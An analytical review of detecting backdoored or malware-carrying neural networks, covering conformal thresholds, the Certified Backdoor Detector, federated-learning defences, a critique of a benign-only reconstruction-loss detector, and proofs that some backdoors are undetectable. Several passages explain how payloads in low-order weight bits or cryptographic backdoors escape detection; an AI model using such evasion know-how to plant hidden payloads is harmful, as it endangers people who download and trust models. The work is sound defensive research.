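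An outlying network may still be benign, so an outlier test alone does not justify deleting its score. NIST's *Grubbs' Test for Outliers* describes a way to detect a single outlier in roughly normal data. The test divides the largest distance from the mean by the standard deviation, which here gives 3.66, well above the critical value of about 2.7 for 20 observations at the 5% level. If the defender is sure the network is benign, its loss is evidence that clean networks sometimes score that high, and deleting it would hide the risk of future false alarms. If the defender is not sure, the network might be an attack, and keeping it would help similar attacks escape detection.

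### The Certified Backdoor Detector

Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *CBD*, apply conformal thresholds to backdoor detection. Their Certified Backdoor Detector takes one correctly classified picture from each class, adds random noise to it 1,024 times, and counts how often the network assigns the noisy copies to each class. The score, which they call local dominant probability, is the largest class share after averaging over the K pictures:

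score = max over classes c of (1/K) × Σₖ P(network assigns xₖ + noise to c).

In a clean network with four classes, noisy copies of pictures mostly stay in their original class, so each class gets about a quarter of the copies. If an attacker has planted a trigger that changes pictures only slightly, every picture is near a region that belongs to the attacker's target class. Noise moves some copies into that region, so the target class gets more than a quarter.

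The defender has no clean networks of the same quality as the suspect, so Xiang and colleagues train shadow models on a small set of clean pictures. They used 5,000 pictures and 100 shadow models each for CIFAR-10, GTSRB (traffic signs) and SVHN (house numbers). Models trained on so little data tend to have higher and more scattered scores than properly trained benign ones, which pushes the threshold up and lets attacks through. As a remedy, a defender may discard the m highest of the N shadow scores as presumed outliers. The p-value becomes

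p = (number of remaining shadow scores at least as high as the suspect's) / (N − m + 1),

and the detector flags the suspect if p is at most 5%.

Discarding scores weakens the guarantee. Xiang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the false positive rate, assuming that real benign networks score no higher than shadow models. The bound varies with the random draw of the calibration set, and its average is (m + l + 1)/(N + 1), where l is α(N − m + 1) rounded down. The table compares this average with their measurements on three common kinds of trigger, with 20 backdoored networks for each combination of trigger and dataset.

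| Shadow scores discarded | Average detection rate | False positives, GTSRB and SVHN | False positives, CIFAR-10 | Average of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2% | 0% | 0% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 86.1% | 0% | 20% | 14.9% |
| 20% | 88.9% | 0% | 25% | 24.8% |

The same score detected 89.4% when Xiang and colleagues chose the threshold with knowledge of the attacks, to maximise detections at a false positive rate of 5%. Setting the threshold from shadow models alone therefore lowered the detection rate by about 12 percentage points. Discarding the top fifth of the scores recovered nearly all of that loss but falsely flagged one in four clean CIFAR-10 networks. Xiang and colleagues say that choosing m may require prior knowledge, so, as with ε, the best value of m cannot be determined from benign scores alone.

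When a fifth of the scores were discarded, ten shadow models detected about as many attacks as 100 in most cases, and both numbers of models gave a 25% false-positive rate on CIFAR-10. But ten models are too few to guarantee a low false-positive rate, and the bound on that rate averages 27% in this setting.

The detector is "certified" because some attacks are sure to exceed the threshold. If the threshold is T, the noise has standard deviation σ, and the network assigns at least a share π of noisy triggered pictures to the target class, then detection is guaranteed for any trigger that changes pictures by less than

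σ × [Φ⁻¹(1 − T) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π)],

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative Gaussian distribution. With σ = 1, π = 0.9 and T = 0.5, the limit is 1.28. Raising T to 0.7 cuts it to 0.76. This is a rare case in which a defender can calculate what a higher threshold costs in missed attacks, without having any attacks to test.

In a separate test with 50 small random triggers per dataset, the best settings guaranteed detection of 98% of the attacks on GTSRB, 84% on SVHN and 98% on CIFAR-10. On TinyImageNet, a harder image dataset, they guaranteed detection of only 40%, although the detector caught 72%. The guarantee covers only triggers that survive noise. Xiang and colleagues report that their detector cannot find WaNet, an attack that subtly warps each picture, but argue that simple noise would disable such a trigger anyway.

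### Thresholds from a pool that may contain attacks

In federated learning, many participants, called clients, train copies of a shared network on their own data and send the results to a server, which averages them. A malicious client can send a tampered copy. Several defences score every client's copy in each round and discard those with high scores. They use thresholds much like those above, but compute them from all the clients in the round, including attackers.

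Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning*, trained an autoencoder on clean updates and set the threshold at the mean reconstruction error of the round's clients, which is the mean-plus-epsilon rule with ε at zero. F1 ranged from 0.87 to 1.00 with 20 to 50 attackers among 100 clients, although this threshold ought to flag half of the benign clients.

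The mean worked as a threshold because the pool included attackers. If 70 benign clients score around 1 and 30 attackers score around 5, the mean is 2.2, which lies between the two groups. Without attackers, the mean falls in the middle of the benign scores. Ben Ghali, Coatrieux and Bellafqira (2025) point out in *FL-CLEANER* that the threshold then wrongly flags almost half of the clients.

Li and colleagues found that discarding half of the updates did negligible harm to the shared network's accuracy when every client was benign. Ben Ghali and colleagues argue that it slows training and reduces accuracy when clients hold different kinds of data and one client's update cannot replace another's. Someone who scans downloaded networks can tolerate even fewer false alarms, since each one means rejecting or investigating a usable network.

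Their own method looks for a gap instead. It accepts clients in order of error, starting with the lowest, until the step to the next error exceeds 30% of the whole range. In their tests, it caught every attacker that tried to wreck the shared network, and excluded less than 1% of benign clients when there were no attackers. On the 20 invented losses, it would accept the first 19 and reject the outlier, because the step from 1.18 to 1.70 is 59% of the range.

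Thresholds that add standard deviations have a different problem in a mixed pool, because attackers inflate the standard deviation. In *Kick Bad Guys Out!* (2026), Han, Wu and colleagues present CustodianFL, a defence that discards clients above the mean plus λ standard deviations. They call this the three-sigma rule, but in tests with ten clients, four of them malicious, λ = 0.5 worked best of the values they tried from 0.5 to 3.

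No number in a list of n can be more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the mean, as Statistics By Jim notes. For ten clients the limit is 2.85, so a true three-sigma rule could never flag any of them. Several attackers also make one another harder to detect. Suppose four of ten clients share one high score and the other six share one low score. The four are then only 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, however large the difference between the two scores, so any λ of 1.5 or more misses them all.

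Cantelli's inequality sets a similar limit, since it applies to any list of numbers. At most 1/(1 + k²) of a pool can be k or more standard deviations above the pool's mean. Hallaji and colleagues used k = 2 on pools of 50 clients with up to ten attackers. Their rule can flag at most nine of 50 clients in a round, so when there were ten attackers, at least one always went unflagged. The shared network still stayed accurate, presumably because one tampered copy among 41 has little influence on the average.

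Even when no one is attacking, a λ of 0.5 would flag 31% of clients if their scores were Gaussian. Han and colleagues reduce this risk with a preliminary check that compares each client's copy with earlier ones and applies the threshold only if something looks suspicious. They also chose λ by looking at attacks, so this threshold is not strictly benign-only. Like Hallaji and colleagues, they assume that most clients are honest.

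A collection of supposedly benign networks can suffer from the same masking. If the network with a loss of 1.70 were an undetected attack, it would raise the three-sigma threshold from 1.29 to 1.58, and the detector would miss later attacks with losses between 1.29 and 1.58.

### How many flags are right

In the earlier Hugging Face example, tampering was so rare that a false positive rate of 10% made nearly every flag wrong. A rate of 1% helps, but not enough. If a share r of networks is tampered with, the detection rate is d and the false positive rate is f, then

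precision = d × r / (d × r + f × (1 − r)).

If 1 network in 1,000 is tampered with, and a detector finds 90% of those at a false positive rate of 1%, only about 8% of the networks it flags have been tampered with.

For half of the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.09%. A conformal threshold needs at least 1,109 benign networks to guarantee that rate. With 20 networks, the lowest rate it can guarantee is 4.8%. At that rate, fewer than 2% of flags would be right, even if the detector still found 90% of attacks.

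A defender can also directly control the share of flagged networks that are benign. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for large numbers of tests, keeps this share at or below a chosen level q on average when used with conformal p-values. The procedure sorts the p-values of N networks, finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest is at most i × q / N, and flags the i networks with the smallest p-values. With q at 10%, flagging 100 networks out of 100,000 requires p-values of 0.0001 or less, which are possible only with at least 9,999 benign networks for calibration.

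## What the mean-plus-epsilon rule detected

The main evidence on how well the mean-plus-epsilon rule detects tampered networks comes from the study in which Gilkarov and Dubin proposed it (*IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security*, 2024). The figures here are from the October 2023 preprint, which has the same abstract. At the highest attack severity, X = 23, the rule detected nearly every hidden payload, but it also flagged about half of the benign networks in three model zoos and 85% in the fourth. At X = 21 and below, it did no better than chance.

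### The experiment

Gilkarov and Dubin used four of the model zoos that Schürholt and colleagues published. The networks classify handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) or everyday pictures (CIFAR-10 and STL-10). *Hyper-Representations for Pre-Training and Transfer Learning* (2022), which describes networks of the same sizes, gives 2,464 weights for MNIST and SVHN and 2,864 for CIFAR-10 and STL-10.

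The zoos probably contain fewer distinct networks than their size suggests. In *Model X-Ray*, Gilkarov and Dubin report about 50,000 networks in the STL-10 zoo. Schürholt and colleagues trained 1,000 networks for each seed-only zoo and saved each one 51 times, once before training and once after each of 50 passes through the training images. That makes 51,000 files, so the 50,000 are probably snapshots of about 1,000 networks. The accuracy figures also suggest that the zoos include partly trained networks, since the digit classifiers in *Model X-Ray* average 81%, while the finished networks in the seed-only MNIST zoo average 91%. If the zoos do include all these snapshots, the detector had to accept barely trained networks as normal.

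Gilkarov and Dubin simulated an attack by writing a piece of real malware into the lowest X bits of every weight, repeating or truncating it to fill the space exactly. They did this to every network in each zoo at all 23 severities, from X = 1 to X = 23, using the same malware throughout a zoo. A network with 2,464 weights can hold only 308 bytes at X = 1 and about 7 kilobytes at X = 23. The smaller of the two malware samples that Foundjem, Chuang and colleagues (2026) hid in much larger networks in *GrayShield* is 134 kilobytes. The experiment therefore tests whether a payload leaves a numerical trace, but on networks too small to carry most real malware.

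Gilkarov and Dubin then fitted the threshold to the reconstruction losses of 70% of a zoo's benign networks and tested it on the other 30% and all the attacked copies.

### The published scores

For every 1,000 networks in a zoo, the test set contains 300 benign networks and 1,000 attacked ones, so 77% of the test networks are attacked. A detector that flags everything would have an accuracy of 77% and an F1 of 0.87. The table compares this baseline with the published results, giving F1 first and then accuracy.

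| X | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 0.91, 85% | 0.94, 89% | 0.89, 80% | 0.92, 87% |
| 22 | 0.74, 64% | 0.90, 85% | 0.68, 54% | 0.48, 39% |
| 21 | 0.64, 53% | 0.60, 50% | 0.53, 38% | 0.42, 34% |
| 20 | 0.58, 47% | 0.47, 39% | 0.49, 35% | 0.42, 34% |
| 16 | 0.61, 50% | 0.51, 42% | 0.51, 37% | 0.42, 34% |
| 1 | 0.61, 50% | 0.51, 43% | 0.52, 37% | 0.42, 34% |
| Flag everything | 0.87, 77% | 0.87, 77% | 0.87, 77% | 0.87, 77% |

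Of the 92 results (23 severities for each of four zoos), only five beat flagging every model: those for all four zoos at X = 23 and for MNIST at X = 22.

### Detection and false positive rates

The published table also has columns for precision and recall, but their headings must be swapped. At X = 1 on CIFAR-10, it lists a precision of 51% and a recall of 77%. The test set has 300 benign and 1,000 attacked networks, so a recall of 77% means the detector correctly flagged 770. If those were only 51% of all flags, it would have flagged about 1,510 networks, which is more than the 1,300 in the test set.

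Swapping the precision and recall headings makes the figures consistent. A recall of 51% means 510 correct flags, and a precision of 77% then means 662 flags in total. The other 152 flags fell on benign networks, so the false positive rate is about 51%. The accuracy comes to 50.6%, close to the published 50%, and F1 does not change. The study's other tables list recall before precision, so this table's headings were probably swapped by mistake.

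The next table gives the detection rates with the headings corrected. The study does not report the false positive rates, which are calculated here from its published figures and could be off by a percentage point or two because of rounding. The benign test networks do not change with X, and a single false positive rate for each zoo fits the published accuracies at all severities.

| | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | SVHN | STL-10 |
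|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, X = 23 | 96% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Detection rate, X = 22 | 68% | 94% | 65% | 36% |
| Detection rate, X = 21 | 54% | 48% | 45% | 30% |
| Detection rate, X = 20 | 47% | 35% | 40% | 30% |
| Detection rate, X = 1 | 51% | 39% | 44% | 30% |
| False positive rate, any X | 52% | 46% | 85% | 50% |

Gilkarov and Dubin say the rule beats random guessing from X = 21 upwards on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, from X = 22 on SVHN, and only at X = 23 on STL-10. In the recomputed rates, however, the rule did about as well as random guessing at X = 21, flagging 54% of attacked and 52% of benign networks on CIFAR-10, and 48% of attacked and 46% of benign networks on MNIST. On SVHN at X = 22, it flagged a smaller share of attacked networks than of benign ones.

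Even at X = 23, the rule would be of little use to someone scanning a repository. On MNIST, where it did best, it would flag about 460 of every 1,000 clean networks.

### Why so many benign networks were flagged

A very small ε leaves the threshold close to the mean benign loss, which should give a false positive rate near 50%. That can't explain the 85% rate on SVHN, however, and the results at X = 1 suggest a second cause.

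Overwriting one bit changes a weight by at most about one part in eight million, so an attacked copy at X = 1 should have practically the same loss as the original. The detection rate at X = 1 is therefore also the share of the whole zoo, fitting and test networks together, that lies above the threshold. On SVHN this share is 44%, although 85% of the benign test networks are above the threshold. If a is the share of the fitting networks above it, then

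0.7 × a + 0.3 × 85% = 44%,

which gives a = 26%. The same calculation for the other zoos shows a large gap on STL-10, a smaller one on MNIST and almost none on CIFAR-10.

| Benign networks above the threshold | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used to fit the threshold | 51% | 36% | 26% | 21% |
| Held out for the test | 52% | 46% | 85% | 50% |

The autoencoder may have caused this gap. Schürholt and colleagues supply their zoos with the training runs already split into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. If Gilkarov and Dubin trained the autoencoder on the 70% and fitted the threshold to the same networks, the threshold would be too low for networks the autoencoder was not trained on. The SVHN zoo is also the most varied of the four. The accuracy of its finished networks has a standard deviation of 8.0 points, compared with 0.9 to 1.4 in the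 other three, so its held-out networks may have been especially hard to reconstruct.

The gap also explains how the rule could flag benign networks more often than attacked ones. Most attacked copies come from networks in the fitting set, which have low losses before the attack. A detection rate below the false positive rate on SVHN and STL-10 therefore does not mean the payload made networks look more normal.

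### Why payloads in the lower bits left no trace

From X = 1 to X = 19, the detection rate in each zoo varies by at most about one percentage point. 32-bit arithmetic explains most of this.

A positive weight can be written as 2^e × (1 + f), where the fraction f takes up 23 bits. The lowest X of these bits form a whole number r between 0 and 2^X − 1, which contributes r × 2^(e − 23) to the weight. If an attacker replaces r with r′, the weight changes by

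(r′ − r) × 2^(e − 23).

r′ and r always differ by less than 2^X, so the weight changes by less than 2^(X − 23) × 2^e, where 2^e is the weight's leading power of two. If r and r′ are both random, the average change is a third of that limit.

A weight of 0.1, for example, equals 2^(−4) × 1.6. The next table shows how far an attacker can move it.

| X | Fraction bits left intact | Limit on the change, relative to 2^e | Possible values of the weight |
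|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 0 | 100% | 0.0625 to 0.125 |
| 22 | 1 | 50% | 0.09375 to 0.125 |
| 21 | 2 | 25% | 0.09375 to 0.1094 |
| 20 | 3 | 12.5% | 0.09375 to 0.1016 |
| 16 | 7 | 0.8% | 0.0996 to 0.1001 |
| 8 | 15 | 0.003% | 0.0999985 to 0.1000004 |

Measurements on larger networks agree with the formula. Foundjem and colleagues overwrote low-order bits in four transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. The largest relative change in the weights was 0.07% at X = 16 and 0.54% at X = 19. Overwriting three more bits made the change 7.6 times as large, close to the eightfold increase the formula predicts.

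The autoencoder's reconstruction error hides changes this small. Suppose it reconstructs a weight of 0.1 as anything between 0.05 and 0.15. At X = 20, the attacker can only change that weight to a value between 0.094 and 0.102, so the changed weight is about as likely as the original to be closer to the reconstruction.

The 2021 autoencoders were about this imprecise. Their R² of 37% to 73% on unseen digit classifiers corresponds to a typical error of 52% to 79% of the weights' standard deviation. A random payload typically changes a weight by less than this error, about 3% of the weights' usual size at X = 20 and 27% at X = 23. The rule probably worked at X = 23 because the loss averages over thousands of weights, so modest shifts in each can add up.

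Gilkarov and Dubin instead attribute the difficulty mainly to weights that stay the same after embedding, which happens when all X payload bits match the bits they replace. In their counts, the number of unchanged weights halves with each extra bit, as it would if the bits were random. But only about 3% of weights stay unchanged at X = 5, and the rule still fails at X = 21. The small size of the changes seems to matter much more than the number of unchanged weights.

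The detection rate departs from the flat pattern at X = 20, where it falls by about four percentage points on CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN before rising again. The attack seems to have lowered the loss of some networks below the threshold, possibly because program files often contain long runs of zeros. Writing zeros into a weight's fraction moves the weight towards zero, and smaller weights tend to have smaller squared errors.

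### The severities at which the rule works

An attacker normally wants the network to keep working, which limits how high X can go. *Model X-Ray* measured how attacks affect the accuracy of the zoo networks.

| Average accuracy | No attack | X = 16 | X = 20 | X = 21 | X = 22 | X = 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45% | 45% | 45% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| MNIST | 81% | 81% | 81% | 80% | 72% | 64% |
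| SVHN | 65% | 65% | 65% | 63% | 56% | 43% |
| STL-10 | 34% | 34% | 34% | 33% | 30% | 25% |

The benign-only rule begins to detect tampering at about the point where the network becomes noticeably worse. At X = 20, the networks worked as well as before and the rule missed the payload. At X = 23, a user who knows roughly how accurate a digit classifier should be could spot the attack by running the network on some test images.

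Full-sized networks lose more accuracy. The same study attacked 20 well-known image classifiers, and at X = 23 the accuracy of every one rounded to zero. At X = 22 the highest accuracy was 11%. At X = 16 none lost more than one percentage point, even though payload made up half of the file. An attacker who fills such a network therefore has strong reason to stay at or near X = 16.

However, an attacker with a large network and a small payload doesn't have to fill every weight. Foundjem and colleagues found that their transformers lost less than one percentage point of accuracy even at X = 23. This is likely because the payloads took up little of the available space. The larger payload, about 9 megabytes, fits into some 3 million weights at X = 23, while a transformer such as BERT-base has over 100 million.

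Overwriting only some of the weights also makes the payload harder to detect. The reconstruction loss is an average over all weights, so altering a sixteenth of them raises it by a sixteenth as much. With an ideal autoencoder, overwriting one fewer bit per weight divides the increase in loss by four. Filling a sixteenth of the weights at X = 23 would then raise the loss about as much as filling all of them at X = 21, where the rule did no better than chance.

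### The same score with an attack-trained threshold

Gilkarov and Dubin also trained detectors on labelled examples of attacks. They used gradient boosting, a faster variant called histogram gradient boosting, and random forests. These standard methods combine many decision trees, each of which classifies a network through a series of yes-or-no questions about its features. They trained the detectors on 80% of the benign and attacked networks and tested them on the rest.

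Half of this test set is attacked, so flagging everything would score an F1 of 0.67, compared with 0.87 in the other experiment. This means F1 and accuracy are not comparable between the two experiments, but detection and false positive rates are. The table gives both rates at X = 23 for detectors that use only the reconstruction loss. The false positive rates are again calculated from the published figures.

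| Zoo | Mean-plus-epsilon: detected | False positives | Gradient boosting: detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 52% | 80% | 10% |
| MNIST | 100% | 46% | 100% | 2% |
| SVHN | 100% | 85% | 97% | 3% |
| STL-10 | 98% | 50% | 97% | 2% |

On three of the zoos, gradient boosting caught almost all attacks while flagging 2% or 3% of benign networks. The losses of benign and attacked networks at X = 23 must therefore barely overlap on these zoos, and the benign-only rule raised so many false alarms because its threshold was in the wrong place. Setting the threshold at a high quantile of the losses of held-out benign networks might have worked nearly as well as gradient boosting, without any attack examples. This is uncertain because gradient boosting can use several cutoffs at once and its benign test networks may have included some that the autoencoder had trained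 on.

A patent application by the same researchers, *System and Method of Preventing Steganographic Attacks* (Dubin and Gilkarov, 2026), describes a version that instead hides data in test networks and sets the threshold using the reconstruction errors of both the original and altered copies. That should give a better threshold, but the detector then no longer relies on benign models alone.

At lower severities, the score itself limits detection, and no threshold on this loss would have found payloads at X = 16. At X = 22, gradient boosting detected 82% of attacks on SVHN with about 17% false positives, but only 51% on CIFAR-10 with about 30% false positives. At X = 21, it was close to guessing on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 and only a little better on the other two datasets.

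### Gradients and raw weights

The attack-trained detectors did much better with more detailed features. The following table shows the detection rate on CIFAR-10, followed by the false positive rate. For each feature, the table includes one of the methods that did well.

| X | Mean-plus-epsilon, loss | Gradient boosting, loss | Random forest, gradients | Histogram gradient boosting, raw weights |
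|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 96%, 52% | 80%, 10% | 95%, 1% | 100%, 0% |
| 22 | 68%, 52% | 51%, 30% | 93%, 1% | 100%, 0% |
| 21 | 54%, 52% | 47%, 43% | 81%, 7% | 100%, 0% |
| 20 | 47%, 52% | 52%, 54% | 63%, 23% | 100%, 0% |
| 18 | 51%, 52% | 59%, 67% | 12%, 87% | 89%, 17% |
| 16 | 51%, 52% | 62%, 65% | 9%, 89% | 25%, 77% |

Given the raw weights, the detector made no errors on any of the four zoos at X = 20, a severity that does no visible damage to these small networks. On MNIST it still caught 96% of attacks at X = 17, with about 10% false positives. The weights therefore contain the information needed to detect these payloads, but it is lost when the autoencoder reduces them to a single number.

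Two features of the experiment make these results hard to interpret, though. The first shows in the lower rows of the table, where some detectors do far worse than guessing. Random forests trained on CIFAR-10 gradients have an accuracy of 10% at every severity from 1 to 17. A likely cause is that each benign network has an attacked twin with the opposite label. At low X the two are nearly identical. If the 80/20 split is random, a test network's twin is in the training data 80% of the time, and a detector that has memorised the twin will give the wrong answer. In the other 20% of cases it can only guess, so the expected accuracy is

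0.8 × 0% + 0.2 × 50% = 10%,

exactly the published figure. A real defender would rarely have the twin of a suspect network, so these results say little about how the detectors would do in practice. At intermediate severities, the twins may have made the detectors look worse than they were.

The payload may have had the opposite effect, because every attacked network in a zoo contains the same malware in the same position. At X = 23, the payload fixes the entire fraction of each weight. If the bits written into a particular weight encode a fraction of 0.5, that weight is 1.5 times a power of two in every attacked network, such as 0.09375 or 0.1875, whereas in benign networks it can also take any value in between. A decision tree can learn to detect those values. Different malware would produce different values, and a detector that had learned the old ones might miss it. These tests used the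 same malware for training and testing, though Gilkarov and Dubin consider the choice of malware unimportant. They acknowledge that the attack leaves traces across all the weights, and they expect the loss and gradient features to work better on attacks confined to part of a network.

### The claim about transfer

Gilkarov and Dubin did not test their claim that benign-only detectors transfer better to new attacks. They built a separate attack-trained detector for every zoo and severity, and tested each one only on the severity it was trained on. For example, a detector trained at X = 23 was never tested on a network attacked at X = 22 or with different malware.

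Testing the benign-only rule on 23 severities that played no part in fitting it does not alone show that it has an advantage over attack-trained detectors. It performed worse than the best attack-trained detector at every severity from 17 to 23, and it remained unknown how much worse an attack-trained detector would perform on a severity it was not trained on. Gilkarov and Dubin could have measured this with the networks they already had by testing each attack-trained detector on the other 22 severities and comparing it with the benign-only rule at the same false positive rate. All 92 tests also used the same kind of attack, overwriting low-order bits in every weight, so they did not cover backdoors or payloads hidden in other ways.

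## The argument that learning no attack helps a detector transfer

Gilkarov and Dubin acknowledge that their benign-only rule was less effective than their attack-trained detectors, but still expect it to transfer better. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. A benign-only rule contains no information about any attack.
2. Any tampering moves the score outside the benign range.
3. An attack-trained detector learns marks peculiar to its training attacks.
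4. So the benign-only rule transfers better to new attacks.

### Depending less on the attack

"Transfers better" can mean that a detector's results depend less on which attack was used, or that it detects more new attacks. Training only on benign models plausibly makes the results depend less on the attack, but that doesn't imply that the detector will catch more new attacks.

A detector that flagged 5% of networks at random would detect 5% of familiar attacks and 5% of new ones, so its detection rate would not fall when the attack changed. Another detector with the same 5% false positive rate might detect 90% of the attacks it trained on and 40% of new ones. Its detection rate would fall by 50 percentage points, but it would still detect eight times as many new attacks as the random detector. The mean-plus-epsilon rule was consistent in the same way as the random detector at severities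 up to 19, where it missed the different payloads at about the same rate.

The drop in performance from familiar to new attacks shows how much a detector trained on attacks relies on its training examples, but not whether a detector trained only on benign models would have done better.

### What a score assumes about attacks

A benign-only threshold uses no examples of attacks, but the detector's designer must also choose a score and decide which of its values are suspicious. Gilkarov and Dubin assume that tampered networks have a higher reconstruction loss, and their rule flags only high values. Benign networks alone cannot confirm this assumption, because it is about attacks. In the earlier four-weight example, one change lowered the loss, so a rule like this would have missed it.

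Knowledge of attacks can also enter a detector's design through trial and error. A researcher who tries five anomaly scores on a set of attacked networks and publishes the best one has used those attacks to design the detector, even if they set the threshold using only benign models.

*A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) makes explicit the hidden assumption in a common definition of an anomaly, which is a point in a region where normal data are rare. Rarity must be measured against something, so the definition needs a reference distribution, µ, that describes the background. If h(x) is the density of normal data at x relative to µ, then x is an anomaly when h(x) is no greater than a chosen level ρ.

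Now suppose someone builds a mixed data set. With probability s = 1/(1 + ρ) they draw a normal point and label it "benign", and otherwise they draw a point from µ and label it "anomalous". The chance that a point x in this mixture is benign is

P(benign | x) = s × h(x) / (s × h(x) + 1 − s),

which is more than one half exactly when h(x) is greater than ρ. The best anomaly detector is therefore the same rule as the best classifier for telling normal data from samples of µ. Steinwart and colleagues also prove that a series of ever better classifiers for the mixture converges on the ideal anomaly detector, and the other way round. In effect, a benign-only detector is a classifier trained against imaginary attacks drawn from µ, even if its designer never thought about µ.

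Different choices of µ can lead to opposite verdicts. Suppose benign scores follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the defender accepts 5% false positives. If µ is uniform over a wide range, the best rule flags scores above 1.96 and below −1.96. If µ is a normal distribution centred on 3, then

h(x) = exp(4.5 − 3x),

which falls steadily as x rises, so the best rule flags only scores above 1.645. A network that scores −4 is a glaring anomaly under the uniform µ and perfectly normal under the other.

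Steinwart and colleagues point out that many popular methods silently assume a uniform µ. One of these is the Gaussian mixture, which Unnervik and Marcel used on the weights of face recognition networks. A uniform background may sound neutral, but it depends on the units of measurement. Suppose the logarithm of the benign loss is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and a defender flags the 5% of benign networks in the sparsest regions:

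| Scale on which µ is uniform | Losses that pass | Loss of 0.3 | Loss of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.26 to 2.32 | Passes | Flagged |
| Logarithm of the loss | 0.38 to 2.66 | Flagged | Passes |

The benign networks are the same in both rows, and they give the defender no reason to prefer one scale to the other.

Under the same framework, benign-only and attack-trained detectors differ less sharply. Practitioners often generate artificial anomalies and train an ordinary classifier to separate them from normal data. Steinwart and colleagues show that this is sound if the artificial anomalies are drawn from a well-chosen µ. An attack-trained detector whose examples cover a very wide range of tampering is therefore close to an anomaly detector with an explicit µ.

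The first premise is still partly right. A designer who uses a uniform background assumes much less about attacks than one who trains on thousands of networks that all contain the same malware. But a vague assumption can also be wrong, and a benign-only detector transfers well only if the attacks it is tested on resemble its µ.

### What breadth costs

A made-up example shows how much the choice of score matters. Suppose a defender summarises each network by 100 features, which are independent and standard normal in benign networks. An attack raises one feature by 3 and leaves the others unchanged. The defender accepts a false positive rate of 5%.

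A detector can add up the squares of all 100 features and flag the network if the total exceeds 124.3. Reconstruction loss is similar because it also adds up squared deviations. Benign networks have an average total of 100, with a standard deviation of 14. The attack raises the average by 3², to 109, so a typical attacked network stays well inside the benign range. The test detects about 16% of attacks, whichever feature they shift.

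Another option is to flag the network if one particular feature exceeds 1.645. This test detects about 91% of attacks on that feature but only 5% of attacks on other features, which is the same as its false positive rate.

The table adds two tests and one attack. One new test flags a network if any feature is more than 3.47 from zero, and the other flags it if the plain sum of the features exceeds 16.4. The new attack raises each of the 100 features by 0.3, so the change has the same Euclidean length as before, √(100 × 0.3²) = 3.

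| Test | Feature 1 rises by 3 | Feature 2 rises by 3 | All features rise by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Feature 1 alone | 91% | 5% | 9% |
| Largest deviation | 35% | 35% | 8% |
| Plain sum | 9% | 9% | 91% |

All four tests are benign-only, because a defender can set every threshold using only benign networks. They differ only in the score, yet their detection rates for the same attack range from 8% to 91%, so being benign-only is not enough to make a detector broad.

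Checking for changes in any feature also detects fewer attacks as the number of features grows. If the defender could narrow the attack down to ten features, a sum of squares over those ten would detect about 49% of attacks. Over 2,464 features, the number of weights in each digit classifier in the model zoo, it would detect 6.5%.

Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, proves that there is a limit to what any test can do here. A goodness-of-fit test checks whether data follow a given distribution without singling out a particular alternative, much as a benign-only detector does. Statisticians call its detection rate its power. Let α be the false positive rate and βᵢ the detection rate for a shift of size K in direction i, where all the directions are at right angles to one another. Then

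Σᵢ (βᵢ − α)² ≤ α(1 − α)(e^(K²) − 1).

The right-hand side does not depend on the number of directions, so it acts as a fixed total that the designer of a test can concentrate on a few directions or spread thinly over many.

With α at 5% and shifts of size 1, the budget is 0.082. That is enough for a detection rate of 25% in at most two directions, or 15% in at most eight. A test that works equally well for all 100 features can't detect more than 7.9% of shifts. The sum-of-squares test detects 5.8%, while a test aimed at the feature that shifted detects 26%.

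But the budget grows very fast with the size of the shift. For shifts of size 3 it is 385, and perfect detection in 100 directions would use at most 90 of that. Janssen's limit therefore doesn't explain why the sum of squares reaches only 16% in the table, and the largest-deviation test does better on attacks that move a single feature. For shifts this large, the limit matters only when there are far more features. With 144 million, one for each weight in the largest network that Le Merrer and Trédan tested, no test could detect more than 5.2% of attacks in every direction.

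Janssen advises statisticians to find out which directions their tests are most sensitive to and, where possible, to choose those directions deliberately. Even a general-purpose test like the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the whole distribution of a sample with the expected one, is, roughly speaking, most sensitive to changes in the median.

### Backdoors that no efficient score can find

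The argument assumes that any tampering moves the score outside the benign range. That assumption already failed for payloads in the lower bits, and it fails for most attacked networks in the 100-feature example. A better score may not fix this. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors can't be detected with any practical score, provided that certain problems in cryptography are as hard as most experts believe.

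They define a backdoor relative to an honest training procedure. The attacker produces a network together with a secret key, and anyone who holds the key can change any input slightly so that the network classifies it differently. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the attacker's networks from honestly trained ones noticeably better than guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. Black-box undetectability covers detectors that can only send the network inputs and observe its answers. White-box undetectability is stronger because it also covers detectors that can read every weight.

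If one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, an attacker can plant a black-box undetectable backdoor whatever the training procedure. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the backdoored network and the original disagree. This result does not rule out detectors that examine the weights, such as those based on reconstruction loss.

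In the white-box setting, the proof covers random Fourier feature networks, which have one hidden layer of cosine neurons with random incoming weights. Only the output layer is trained. Assuming certain lattice problems are hard, the backdoor is undetectable even to someone who has all the weights and the training data. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the problems involve finding unusually short steps between its points. The assumption is mild for its kind because it requires only that no efficient algorithm solves these problems on every lattice.

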